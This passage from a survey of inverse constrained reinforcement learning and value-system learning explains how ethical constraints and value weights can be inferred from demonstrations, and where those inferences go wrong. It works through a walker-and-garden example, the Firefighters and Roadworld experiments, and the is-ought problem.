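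Zhang and colleagues also considered constraints whose form is known except for a single number, such as the position of a wall. From one trajectory, their method estimated a wall's position as −2.98 when the true position was −3, although for another robot the estimate was −2.05. The method can learn this much from one trajectory only because it assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Zhang and colleagues do not expect this assumption to hold exactly, and people are often far from optimal. If a walker takes a slower route because they have never noticed the garden gate, the method would wrongly infer a constraint.

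### Confidence when demonstrations are few

A designer with only a few demonstrations needs to know how much to trust the inferred constraint. The variational method learns a distribution over constraints but then acts on its average, which gives little indication of how much data it is based on. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level $\lambda$ and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

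They explain the feasibility of a trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$, as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. Since the data never settle this fraction completely, they represent it with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. Its two parameters, minus one each, act as counts of the evidence for and against the trajectory. The method then uses a cautious estimate $\phi^*$, chosen so that the true fraction is at least this high with probability $\lambda$:

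$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = \lambda$$

Suppose that two recorded trips resemble the one in question and there is no evidence against it. The Beta distribution then has a mean of 0.75, but at 90% confidence $\phi^*$ is 0.46. With nine such trips the mean is 0.91 and $\phi^*$ is 0.79, and with ninety-nine they are 0.99 and 0.98. The constraint is therefore strict when there are few demonstrations and relaxes as more are added. In the actual method, a neural network compares each new trajectory with every demonstration and produces fractional counts.

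This also lets the designer check whether there are enough demonstrations. If the constraint at the chosen confidence level is so strict that the best policy under it earns too little reward, the designer can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested both options on the walker robot. At 80% confidence, violations ended up below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward grew with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 70% confidence, violations fell below 30% on all five robots except the pendulum, where the earlier methods had also failed.

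Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take these violation rates as a sign that the confidence levels hold, but being 70% sure that a constraint is strict enough is not the same as obeying the true constraint on 70% of runs. Even a perfectly calibrated method could fail one test and pass the other. Few people would accept a moral prohibition that an agent breaks on up to 30% of its runs. They state that nothing in their method guarantees zero violations. The method also assumes that demonstrators never make mistakes and that the task reward is known in advance. The robot experiments took about 80 hours on average on two high-end graphics processors.

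The fraction of people who approve is an attractive measure for a policy that has to serve a group, but the robot experiments involved no human judgments, since all the demonstrations came from trained agents that obeyed the same rule. With real people who disagree, a low $\phi^*$ could mean either that many of them object to a trajectory or that the record contains few trajectories like it, and more data would fix only the second problem.

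## Telling an ethical constraint from a taste, a habit or a mistake

The walker's ten trips, none of them through the garden, are about 57,000 times more likely under a ban than if the walker had no objection to the garden. But suppose the walker merely dislikes the garden, with a penalty of 3 on the scale where each minute has a penalty of 1. The garden route then has a total reward of −5 and a probability of 0.090, so this person would avoid it on ten trips in a row with probability $0.910^{10}$, or about 39%. The ten trips therefore favour a ban over this dislike by only 2.6 to 1.

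The garden might also just be a bad route. If the gate were on the far side and the trip through it took eight minutes, someone with no constraint and no dislike would stay out of the garden on all ten trips 95% of the time. An observer who knows the task reward can allow for this, and Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition. They characterise every cost function $c$ that fits a demonstrator's behaviour under a known task reward $r$. If the demonstrator never takes an action that would have earned more than their own behaviour does, that action must carry extra cost:

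$$\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; Q^r(s,a) > V^r(s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$$

$V^r(s)$ is the reward the demonstrator can expect from state $s$ onwards, $Q^r(s,a)$ is the expected reward if they first take action $a$, and $V^c$ and $Q^c$ are the corresponding costs. An action the demonstrator didn't take gets no extra cost if it would have earned no more reward, so avoiding an action is evidence of a constraint only if the person gave up reward by avoiding it.

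This condition is only as reliable as the task reward. If the reward counts only walking time, it is wrong for a walker with hay fever who takes a longer route to avoid pollen, and the detour is then mistaken for evidence of an ethical constraint.

### Changing the situation

The observer could learn a lot from roadworks that add six minutes to both the pavement and the long way round. The person with the penalty of 3 would then take the garden about 98% of the time, because it is worth −5 to them and the alternatives are worth −9 and −10. A person with a ban would still never take it. One trip that avoids the garden during the roadworks would therefore favour the ban by 41 to 1, as much evidence as 39 ordinary trips would give.

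Someone with a penalty of 20 would also avoid the garden during the roadworks, so this behaviour doesn't show that the constraint is absolute. No finite series of tests can show that, because the penalty could be larger than every temptation in the series. For a robot, the difference between an absolute constraint and a large penalty matters only if it will face stronger reasons to cross than its demonstrators did, such as a medical emergency.

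Longer detours also measure only how strongly someone avoids the garden. To find out why, an observer has to vary something that matters under only one of the explanations. The table gives the probability, under the maximum entropy model, that each of five people takes the garden route. All five seldom or never take it on an ordinary day. The last column gives the probabilities after somebody has told them that the route exists and takes two minutes.

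| Person | Ordinary day | Roadworks | Owner's invitation | Winter, no pollen | Told about the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out trespassing | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Minds trespassing (penalty of 3) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Has hay fever (penalty of 3) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Has never noticed the gate | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Thinks the route takes five minutes | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

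All five rows differ, but an observer who saw only ordinary days and roadworks could distinguish only two kinds of people. The person with a firm principle and the person who has never noticed the gate differ only in the last column, since an invitation would alert the second person to the gate. It is also hard to know which columns to include, because nobody would check winter trips without first thinking of hay fever. Records from other people help a little, as they are unlikely to all have hay fever.

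### Learning one constraint from several tasks

The roadworks test suggests a general method of watching people pursue different goals in the same place and looking for what they avoid whatever the goal. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) develops this method, using a kitchen as an example. Someone making toast and someone washing up have different goals, but neither should break the plates. Each task $k$ has its own known reward $r^k$ and demonstrator policy $\pi_E^k$, and all the tasks share one unknown constraint $c$.

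Kim and colleagues set this up as a zero-sum game. One side picks a policy for every task, and the other picks a single constraint:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K > 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\, r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\, r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big]$$

$J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\lambda^k$ is the weight of the constraint in task $k$. The algorithm starts with a guess at $c$ and finds, for each task, the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the constraint. It does this by raising $\lambda^k$ while $J(\pi, c)$ is above the limit and lowering it while $J(\pi, c)$ is below. Then, from among the constraints that the demonstrators satisfy, it picks a new $c$ whose expected total is as high as possible for all the policies found so far, relative to the demonstrators. It repeats both steps. The resulting constraint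 forbids high-reward behaviour that the demonstrators could have chosen but didn't.

With a single task, this procedure, like the earlier methods, tends to forbid whatever the demonstrator didn't do, because the learner acts with some randomness and occasionally visits every state it can reach. In the earlier example, it would forbid the alley as well as the garden. If the walker also has an errand at a bakery at the far end of the alley and uses the alley to get there, a constraint forbidding the alley would count against the demonstrator, so the algorithm drops it. The garden stays forbidden as long as no errand takes the walker through it.

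How many tasks are enough? To pin down the constraint completely, up to its scale, Kim and colleagues' proof uses as many demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs. None may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must cost every one of them some reward. On the 9-by-9 grid that Scobee and Sastry used, with eight moves from each square, that means 648 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this too strong a goal for realistic problems, and prove something weaker. If the tasks are a random sample from some distribution, a number of tasks proportional to

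$$\frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}$$

is enough for the learner to be nearly as safe and as successful as the demonstrators on new tasks from the same distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $T$ is the length of a task, $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ is the number of candidate constraints and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error per step. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The guarantee covers the average task, so it allows serious violations in a rare one. This is a real weakness for ethics, because rare situations are often where a principle matters most.

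Kim and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as one violation. The algorithm had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations of ten tasks with different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the layout, and the resulting policies matched the demonstrators in both reward and violations. Inferring constraints one record at a time and merging them afterwards may therefore fail, because each constraint may already contain errors that merging does not remove.

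The method requires knowing the reward of every task. Kim and colleagues discuss an alternative by Lindner and colleagues that doesn't need the rewards. It treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and lets the learner only mix demonstrated behaviours. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task.

Data from more tasks distinguish a constraint from the goals of particular tasks, but not from a taste that the person has in all of them. Hay fever keeps the walker out of the garden whether the walk is to the shop, the bakery or the station. Principles that depend on circumstances cause the opposite problem, because they break the assumption that all the tasks share a single constraint. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway, where a small gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good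 weather but not at high speed in bad weather. Pooling data from the two conditions would suggest that the small gap is always acceptable, unless the state description includes speed and weather.

### When a constraint hides what someone wants

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) examines how much an observer can learn about what people want when a constraint keeps them from pursuing it fully. It takes the constraints as known and infers the reward, the reverse of constraint inference. The same ambiguity between reward and constraint arises in both problems.

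Their smallest example has one state and two actions, worth 0 and 2, with a rule that the second action may make up at most three quarters of all choices. The maximum entropy model predicts that a person will choose the second action 88% of the time without the rule and exactly 75% with it. But someone with no rule would also choose it 75% of the time if they found it worth only 1.1 more than the first, and so would someone who follows the rule and finds it worth 10 more. When a rule is limiting someone's choices, their behaviour therefore gives a lower bound on how much more they value the restricted action, but no upper bound.

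In general, the rewards that fit such behaviour under the maximum entropy model are

$$\nabla f(\mu_E) \;+\; \mathcal{U} \;+\; \operatorname{cone}\{\Psi_i : \text{constraint } i \text{ is binding}\}$$

The first term is a reward that would produce the observed behaviour without any constraints, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the potential shaping changes, which never affect behaviour. The constraint adds the last term. $\Psi_i$ lists the costs that constraint $i$ assigns to each state and action, and "cone" means that one can add any non-negative multiple of them. For the walker, one can add any amount of enjoyment of the garden to the reward, because the constraint cancels it out.

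This ambiguity does no harm until the setting changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward must equal the true reward up to an added constant to give the right policy under all small changes in the transitions and all settings of the constraints. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, behaviour in one setting is never enough to identify it this precisely. Restricting what the reward can depend on can solve this. The restriction is sufficient if no nonzero reward in the permitted class is a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs. If the transitions are known, one can check this by comparing the ranks of three matrices.

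In the walker's case, the condition fails if "enters the garden" is on the list of things a person might like or dislike and is also the quantity that the constraint limits. To separate taste from principle this way, an observer would have to assume in advance that nobody likes or dislikes entering the garden, and nothing in the behaviour supports that assumption.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells with two goal cells worth 0.5 each and two areas that the agent could visit only rarely. They then lifted the limits on these areas and measured how far each method fell short of the best possible result. IRL that took the constraints into account fell short by practically nothing when the reward could depend only on the 20 border cells, and by 0.0017 when each of the 36 cells had a separate value. Ordinary IRL, which ignored the constraints, fell short by 0.29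 with the border cells and 0.59 with all the cells. With the limits in place, the all-cells version of ordinary IRL had been only 0.01 short, so its good score in the original setting did not show how poorly it would do once the limits were lifted.

### Constraints that include a safety margin

Even a demonstrator who avoids things purely on principle may avoid more than the principle covers. For example, a walker who objects only to trampling flower beds may have a strong dog on a long lead. Within a metre of a bed, the walker can't stop the dog from jumping in, so they stay further away. Standing at the edge of a bed doesn't violate the principle, but the walker never does it in the recorded walks.

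In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube. This tube contains every state from which a violation is unavoidable, including the failure set, where the violation has already happened. The tube depends on what the demonstrator is able to do. A driver with poor brakes has a larger tube than a driver with good brakes, although both want to avoid the same tree.

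The proof has two steps. First, anyone who succeeds in avoiding the failure set must also stay out of the tube, since there is no way back from it. A rule against entering the tube therefore leads to exactly the same best policies as a rule against failing, and safe demonstrations alone can't tell the two rules apart. Second, suppose that the algorithm compares how often the demonstrator and an unconstrained learner visit each state $s$, and assigns the cost

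$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho^{\hat\pi_0}(s)}{\rho^{\pi_E}(s)}$$

The learner's randomness takes it to every state, so the numerator is always positive. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so the denominator is zero there and the cost is infinite. Everywhere else, the demonstrator's own randomness keeps the denominator above zero, so the cost is infinite only inside the tube.

In practice demonstrators do not visit every safe state, and Qadri and colleagues rely on having many tasks to fill the gaps. They used Kim and colleagues' algorithm with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car steering past a round obstacle. One version of the car could turn and change speed sharply, and the other had less than half as much control. The learned constraints roughly matched the tubes that a standard solver computed for each car. The agile car's tube nearly coincided with the obstacle, while the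 sluggish car's was larger. Many earlier experiments used agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues say this gave researchers the impression that constraint inference recovers the failure set.

Whether such a constraint suits a different agent depends on who provided the demonstrations. A constraint learned from a very agile demonstrator works for a clumsier agent, which can add its own margin when it plans. If the demonstrator is clumsier than the agent, the agent inherits a margin it doesn't need. For example, a robot without a dog would keep a metre away from every flower bed because it learned from someone who had one. A constraint learned from a moderately agile demonstrator makes even a clumsier agent too cautious, because the agent adds its own margin to the demonstrator's.

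Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems with different abilities and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The safety margins differ between systems, so they mostly drop out, leaving something close to the failure set. This works because the systems share one failure set. Applied to people with different principles, the same method would discard every objection that they don't all share.

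The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator avoids things only because of the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) starts with a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety, and learns a filter that corrects the controller's unsafe actions. Yang and Sibai state that if the demonstrator departs from this controller for any reason other than safety, the algorithm adds the safe states they skipped to the constraint. The method did well on four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, but Yang and Sibai had built the demonstrators from the reference controllers and correct safety filters, so the demonstrators had no habits. Yang and Sibai call the enlarged constraint conservative, which is fair for a safety filter, where too much caution reduces performance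 somewhat. For ethics it is an error, because it attributes to someone an objection that they don't have.

### Constraint inference or plain IRL

If constraints are so hard to separate from rewards, it is worth asking whether to infer them as constraints at all. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued in 2024 that the extra machinery is unnecessary. For a single task, constraint inference nests three optimisations, over the cost function, its weight $\lambda$ and the policy. But if every positive multiple of a permitted cost function is also permitted, the weight is redundant, because the cost function can absorb it:

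$$\max_{c}\max_{\lambda > 0}\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r-\lambda c)-J(\pi, r-\lambda c) \;=\; \max_{c}\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r-c)-J(\pi, r-c)$$

The simplified method is ordinary IRL with the known task reward built in. Hugessen and colleagues added practical measures, including keeping the learned costs positive, pushing them towards zero in states the demonstrator visited, and estimating future rewards and future costs with separate networks. Across simulated control tasks, the method did as well as the earlier ones or better. It gives up Kim and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, which requires a bounded set of cost functions, but Hugessen and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually fall outside that guarantee anyway.

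Yue and colleagues agree that the simpler method, which they call inverse reward correction, is more efficient. Their upper bound on the samples it needs is lower than the one for constraint inference by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Constraint inference needs the extra samples to estimate which unused actions would have earned more. These are upper bounds, so the gap on a particular problem could be much smaller. Yue and colleagues object that a correction may not transfer to a new setting, because it is a fixed amount added to the reward, and a large enough change in the task reward or the transitions can outweigh it. A cost function with a limit still constrains the policy after such a change, and they prove that it preserves safety where the critical regions of the old and new settings overlap.

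This is the earlier contrast between a penalty and a limit. During the roadworks, an agent with a correction of −3 goes through the garden on 98% of trips, while an agent with a limit of 9% raises the weight from 3 to 9 and stays within the limit. Kim and colleagues' method also sets the weight separately for each task, and they give this as the reason ordinary IRL on the pooled demonstrations would not achieve the same result.

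So the dispute is partly about whether people's principles work more like penalties or more like limits. Demonstrations from one task can't settle this, and Hugessen and colleagues' benchmark results don't help, because both explanations predict equal performance on the original task. Plain IRL is the better choice for an agent that will stay in the setting it learned from, because it is simpler. Yue and colleagues have the stronger case when the ethical constraints will be used elsewhere, provided the demonstrations include some situations where breaking the rule was tempting.

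### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All these methods assume something about how well people pursue their goals. Random slips are easier to handle than systematic mistakes. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their demonstrators' actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the policy it learned was as safe as the demonstrators and earned more reward. By contrast, the person in the table who mistakenly thinks that the garden route takes five minutes behaves exactly like someone with hay fever until winter comes or somebody corrects the mistake.

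Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They split behaviour into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever process turns the reward into a policy, including all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the result, $p(R) = \pi$, and many pairs give the same result. Three of them for the walker are:

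- a competent planner with a reward that counts trespassing as bad
- a planner that always does the worst thing it can, with a reward that counts trespassing as good
- a planner that ignores the reward and simply does what the walker does in each situation, with any reward at all.

More data do not help, because all three pairs fit the walker's complete policy in every possible situation, including the roadworks and the owner's invitation. The comparisons in the table work only because they assume that all five people have the same planner, the maximum entropy model, and differ only in what they want or believe.

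Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. The third explanation needs no reward and may well be simpler than the truth, since an accurate account of human biases would be long.

To make the inference possible again, the observer needs an assumption about the planner that doesn't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because making them amounts to deciding which parts of someone's behaviour count as mistakes. One example is the maximum entropy model, which assumes that people make serious errors less often than minor ones and know what their options are. The observer can also measure a person's errors where the goal is clear, for example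 by asking them to reach the shop as fast as they can, and then assume that they make the same errors elsewhere. Or the observer can ask people what they were trying to do and assume that the answers are mostly honest and accurate.

Everyday inference can still work, because some explanations are implausible enough to rule out safely by assumption, such as that the walker wants to trespass and fails every time. The result matters more when the competing explanations are all plausible. We cannot tell by common sense whether a stranger avoids the garden out of respect or because they have misjudged its length, so an algorithm that reports one of these answers relies partly on its designer's assumptions.

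### From "people avoid this" to "this is wrong"

Even if an observer has established that the walker knows the route, has no hay fever and stays out of the garden deliberately, that doesn't show that the walker thinks trespassing is wrong. They might be afraid of the owner. If the owner catches one trespasser in ten and lectures each one caught for half an hour, crossing adds three minutes to the trip on average, which has the same effect as the penalty of 3. Or they might keep to the pavement because everyone else does and they don't want to stand out. Observing trips at night or while the owner is away would help to distinguish these motives from a principle, though a timid person may avoid the garden even then.

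An act is not wrong just because people think it is. When wrongdoing is common, the algorithms learn to treat it as permissible. A hard constraint has a likelihood of zero as soon as one person breaks it, and a soft constraint settles at the usual level of violation, so records of drivers who routinely speed would yield a limit above the legal one. Avoidance can also be wrong. Taxi drivers who refuse to pick up passengers in a poor district, for example, may lose fares by staying away. Constraint inference treats giving up reward to avoid something as evidence of a constraint, so the algorithm would report the district as forbidden.

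These cases reflect David Hume's point that statements about what is the case do not, on their own, entail statements about what ought to be. An inferred constraint only describes which actions people avoid, and better statistics would not turn that description into a reason to avoid them.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment – What Will Keep Systems Accountable?*, argue more broadly against relying on IRL for ethics, in response to the suggestion that machines could acquire human values by inferring rewards from human conduct. They argue that ethical judgement involves social norms that simple models of behaviour do not capture. What a norm requires can depend on earlier events, as when a promise made last week creates a duty today. Judgements of people's conduct also depend on counterfactuals, such as what else someone could have done. Accountability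 matters too, because when a person does something questionable, others can ask which rule they were following and argue about whether it applied. A learned reward function gives them no comparable rule to dispute. The paper favours a hybrid of learning and explicitly represented norms.

People who build agents that learn ethics from examples can grant Hume's point and most of the rest. Their best reply is that they never meant to derive an "ought" from behaviour. The "ought" comes from a separate premise, for instance that a robot running errands for someone should not do what that person would refuse to do on principle. Behaviour only fills in the details. The premise is as open to debate as any other moral claim, but one can accept it without believing that the person's principles are correct. Programmers who write the rules by hand need a similar premise, since their rules also come from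 what some people happen to think. And in the situation that Noothigattu and colleagues describe, where an agent can watch a society but has no access to its rules, the agent can learn only from examples.

This is a good reply to the charge of faulty logic, but the words "on principle" raise the earlier difficulty again. A user's hay fever is no reason for the robot to owe the garden's owner any restraint, so even the modest premise requires telling principles apart from tastes, fears and mistakes. The premise also doesn't protect people outside the group. If the users are the taxi drivers, it requires the robot to avoid the poor district too, and someone has to overrule it on other grounds.

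Behaviour is much better evidence of ethical constraints when the demonstrators know what their demonstrations are for. If someone is asked to show how a considerate person would get to the shop, their route is evidence of how they think one ought to act. They may still be wrong, show off or overlook a case. But the instruction removes much of the ambiguity that no algorithm could remove from records of ordinary walks. For example, a person with hay fever who wants to demonstrate consideration has no reason to avoid a garden whose owner has invited them in, at least outside the pollen season.

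## Learning what each value means and how much weight a person gives it

Even a demonstration with a stated purpose can be ambiguous. Two people asked to show a considerate route to the shop may take different ones because they mean different things by "considerate", or because one cares more about getting there quickly. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat meaning and weight as separate problems. Their method first learns a value grounding for each named value, a function that scores how well a trajectory agrees with that value. It then holds the groundings fixed and infers one person's value weights from what that person does.

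Someone has to supply the list of values. Travel time can be on it, under the name of efficiency, so the method doesn't need a known task reward as constraint inference does. In exchange, the list has to include everything that matters to the person. If $R_i(s,a)$ is the score of a single step on value $i$, a trip's score $A_i$ adds up its steps, and the person's reward is again a weighted sum:

$$A_i(\tau) = \sum_t R_i(s_t,a_t), \qquad R_w(\tau) = \sum_i w_i A_i(\tau), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

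In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' running example, a driver chooses between a short but congested route through the city centre and a motorway that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. Efficiency is negative travel time, and sustainability is negative fuel consumption. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability 1.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
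|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway even though it scores lower on efficiency, the value they care about most. They give efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, but the motorway's lead of 0.8 on sustainability is still larger than twice its deficit of 0.3 on efficiency. The driver would choose the city centre only if they gave efficiency more than about 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. A driver who put efficiency strictly first and used sustainability only to break ties would also take the city centre.

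### Learning the meaning from graded comparisons

An observer could also try to learn a grounding from behaviour, by watching someone who cares only about sustainability. But optimal behaviour shows only which option is best, not how the others rank. If this person always takes the train, any reward that ranks the train first fits the behaviour, whether it ranks the motorway above or below the city centre. The observer therefore can't tell which of those two routes is more sustainable, which is what a driver who can't take the train needs to know.

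Comparisons also leave some ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a data source by whether its ambiguity would change the result in the intended use. The intended use here is demanding because a grounding has to help rank trajectories correctly under any weights a person might have.

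Plain comparisons are not enough for this. The judgement that the city centre is quicker than the motorway leaves open how much quicker, and the driver's choice depends on that. If the gap in efficiency were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same weights would favour the city centre. The method therefore uses graded comparisons, in which an expert gives a number $y$ between 0 and 1 for how much better trajectory $\tau$ does on the value than trajectory $\tau'$:

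$$y = \frac{e^{A_i(\tau)}}{e^{A_i(\tau)} + e^{A_i(\tau')}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which usually gives the probability that a judge will prefer one option to another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use it as a fixed scale for grades, on which 0.5 means the two trajectories do equally well. Compared with the motorway, the city centre gets 0.574 on efficiency and 0.310 on sustainability. Taking $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$ of these grades recovers the differences of 0.3 and −0.8.

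A neural network with parameters $\theta$ then scores the trajectories itself and predicts each grade, $p_\theta(\tau,\tau')$, with the same formula. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual grades:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(\tau,\tau',y)\in D_i} \Big[\, y \log p_\theta(\tau,\tau') + (1-y)\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tau,\tau')\big) \Big]$$

The loss is lowest when each prediction equals its grade. If an untrained network scores the two routes equally on efficiency, it predicts 0.5. Training it towards the grade of 0.574 raises the city centre's score relative to the other route's until the gap reaches 0.3. Each value has its own set of comparisons $D_i$ and its own network.

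Few people could give such precise grades. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting them rate each trajectory on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and using the ratings in the formula in place of the scores. Ratings of 4 and 3 then produce a grade of 0.731. But this treats one rating point as one unit of the value, so switching sustainability from a five-point to a ten-point scale would roughly halve the weight the second stage finds for it. Direct grades are hard to tell apart at the extremes, where a score difference of 5 corresponds to 0.993 and a difference of 10 to 0.99995.

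### What the comparisons determine

Suppose the network can represent the true grounding and training reaches the minimum of the loss. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that the learned score of every trajectory in the data then equals its true score plus the same constant. The result also requires a chain of comparisons linking every trajectory to every other. Otherwise, each group of linked trajectories has its own constant, and scores from different groups aren't comparable.

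The constant does no harm. A second result says that the true groundings $A_i$ and the learned ones $\hat A_i$ rank trajectories identically under every set of weights if

$$A_i(\tau) = b\,\hat A_i(\tau) + K_i \quad \text{for every value } i, \text{ with } b > 0$$

The constant $K_i$ can differ from value to value because it adds the same amount to every trajectory, but the scale $b$ has to be the same for all the values. Suppose someone converts the driver's efficiency scores from hours to minutes, which makes them −108 and −126. With weights of 2 and 1, the city centre now totals −218 and the motorway −253.2, so the choice reverses. To undo the effect of the conversion, the weight on efficiency has to fall from 2 to 1/30. Sustainability then has 30 times the weight of efficiency instead of half, although the driver's priorities haven't changed.

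A weight is therefore an exchange rate between two units, so the claim that efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability means nothing until someone states the units. Likewise, comparing or averaging different people's weights makes sense only if all the weights refer to the same groundings.

The third result is that the first stage can recover the true grounding exactly from comparisons among $p+1$ trajectories, if the grounding is a weighted sum of $p$ features. The recovered grounding is correct even for trajectories that nobody has compared. For this to work, the matrix with one row per trajectory, containing its feature totals and a 1, must have rank $p+1$. The trajectories then provide $p$ independent differences, one for each unknown coefficient. With time and fuel as the features, three routes are enough, as long as their totals don't lie on a straight line. This is a best case,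 because it requires exact grades and assumes that the grounding is linear in the chosen features.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

Behaviour is better suited to the second stage because the groundings already score every option, including those the person never takes, so only one number per value is still unknown. Behaviour is also easier to collect than expert grades. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider value surveys hard to scale because of the amount of human supervision they need.

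The algorithm is maximum entropy IRL with the value scores as features. It starts with arbitrary weights, computes the policy they imply, and updates each weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_w(s,a)\big)\, R_i(s,a)$$

$\rho_E$ and $\rho_w$ are the occupancy measures of the person and the current policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. The sum is the usual gradient, which is the person's average score on value $i$ minus the policy's.

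Under the maximum entropy model, the driver with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability takes the motorway on 55% of trips. Starting from weights of 1 and 1, the model predicts 62%, so the algorithm raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the weight on sustainability until the prediction falls to 55%. But a single choice between two routes can't determine two weights. A driver with weights of 0 on efficiency and 0.25 on sustainability also takes the motorway 55% of the time. A different pair of routes would distinguish the two drivers. If both routes use the same amount of fuel but one scores 1 point higher on efficiency, the original driver takes it 88% of the time and the other driver takes it half the time.

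### The Firefighters and Roadworld experiments

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on two simulated problems. Firefighters models a fire in a high-rise building, using 400 states and five actions. Its two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the consequences. For example, gathering information about an unfamiliar building scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Roadworld uses 714 road segments from Shanghai, and its three values are sustainability (low fuel consumption), efficiency (short travel time) and comfort (lower on faster roads).

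To learn the groundings, they generated 10,000 graded comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. They then checked, under various weights, whether the learned groundings ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories the same way as the true groundings. The rankings always agreed in Roadworld, where the groundings are linear in the features, and agreed for 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs in Firefighters, where the scores follow rules that depend on the situation.

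For the second stage, they simulated agents with known weights. In Firefighters, all six sets of learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones, even with the learned groundings. In Roadworld, the learned policies chose the same routes as the original agents except where routes tied, but some of the learned weights were far from the true ones. The table shows four of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

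| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The errors arise because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights on efficiency and sustainability can lead to the same routes. The agent with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 gives no weight to sustainability, but the method infers a positive one. This error doesn't change the agent's routes on the same roads, but it could on others. Given two equally comfortable roads, the original agent takes the faster one however much fuel it uses. An agent with the learned weights takes the slower one if the faster one uses more than about three extra units of fuel per unit of time saved. To correct the weights,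 an observer would need to see trips where the faster road uses more fuel.

The units also depend on the map. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divided each type of score by the highest path cost in the network, so the same driver could have different weights in another city.

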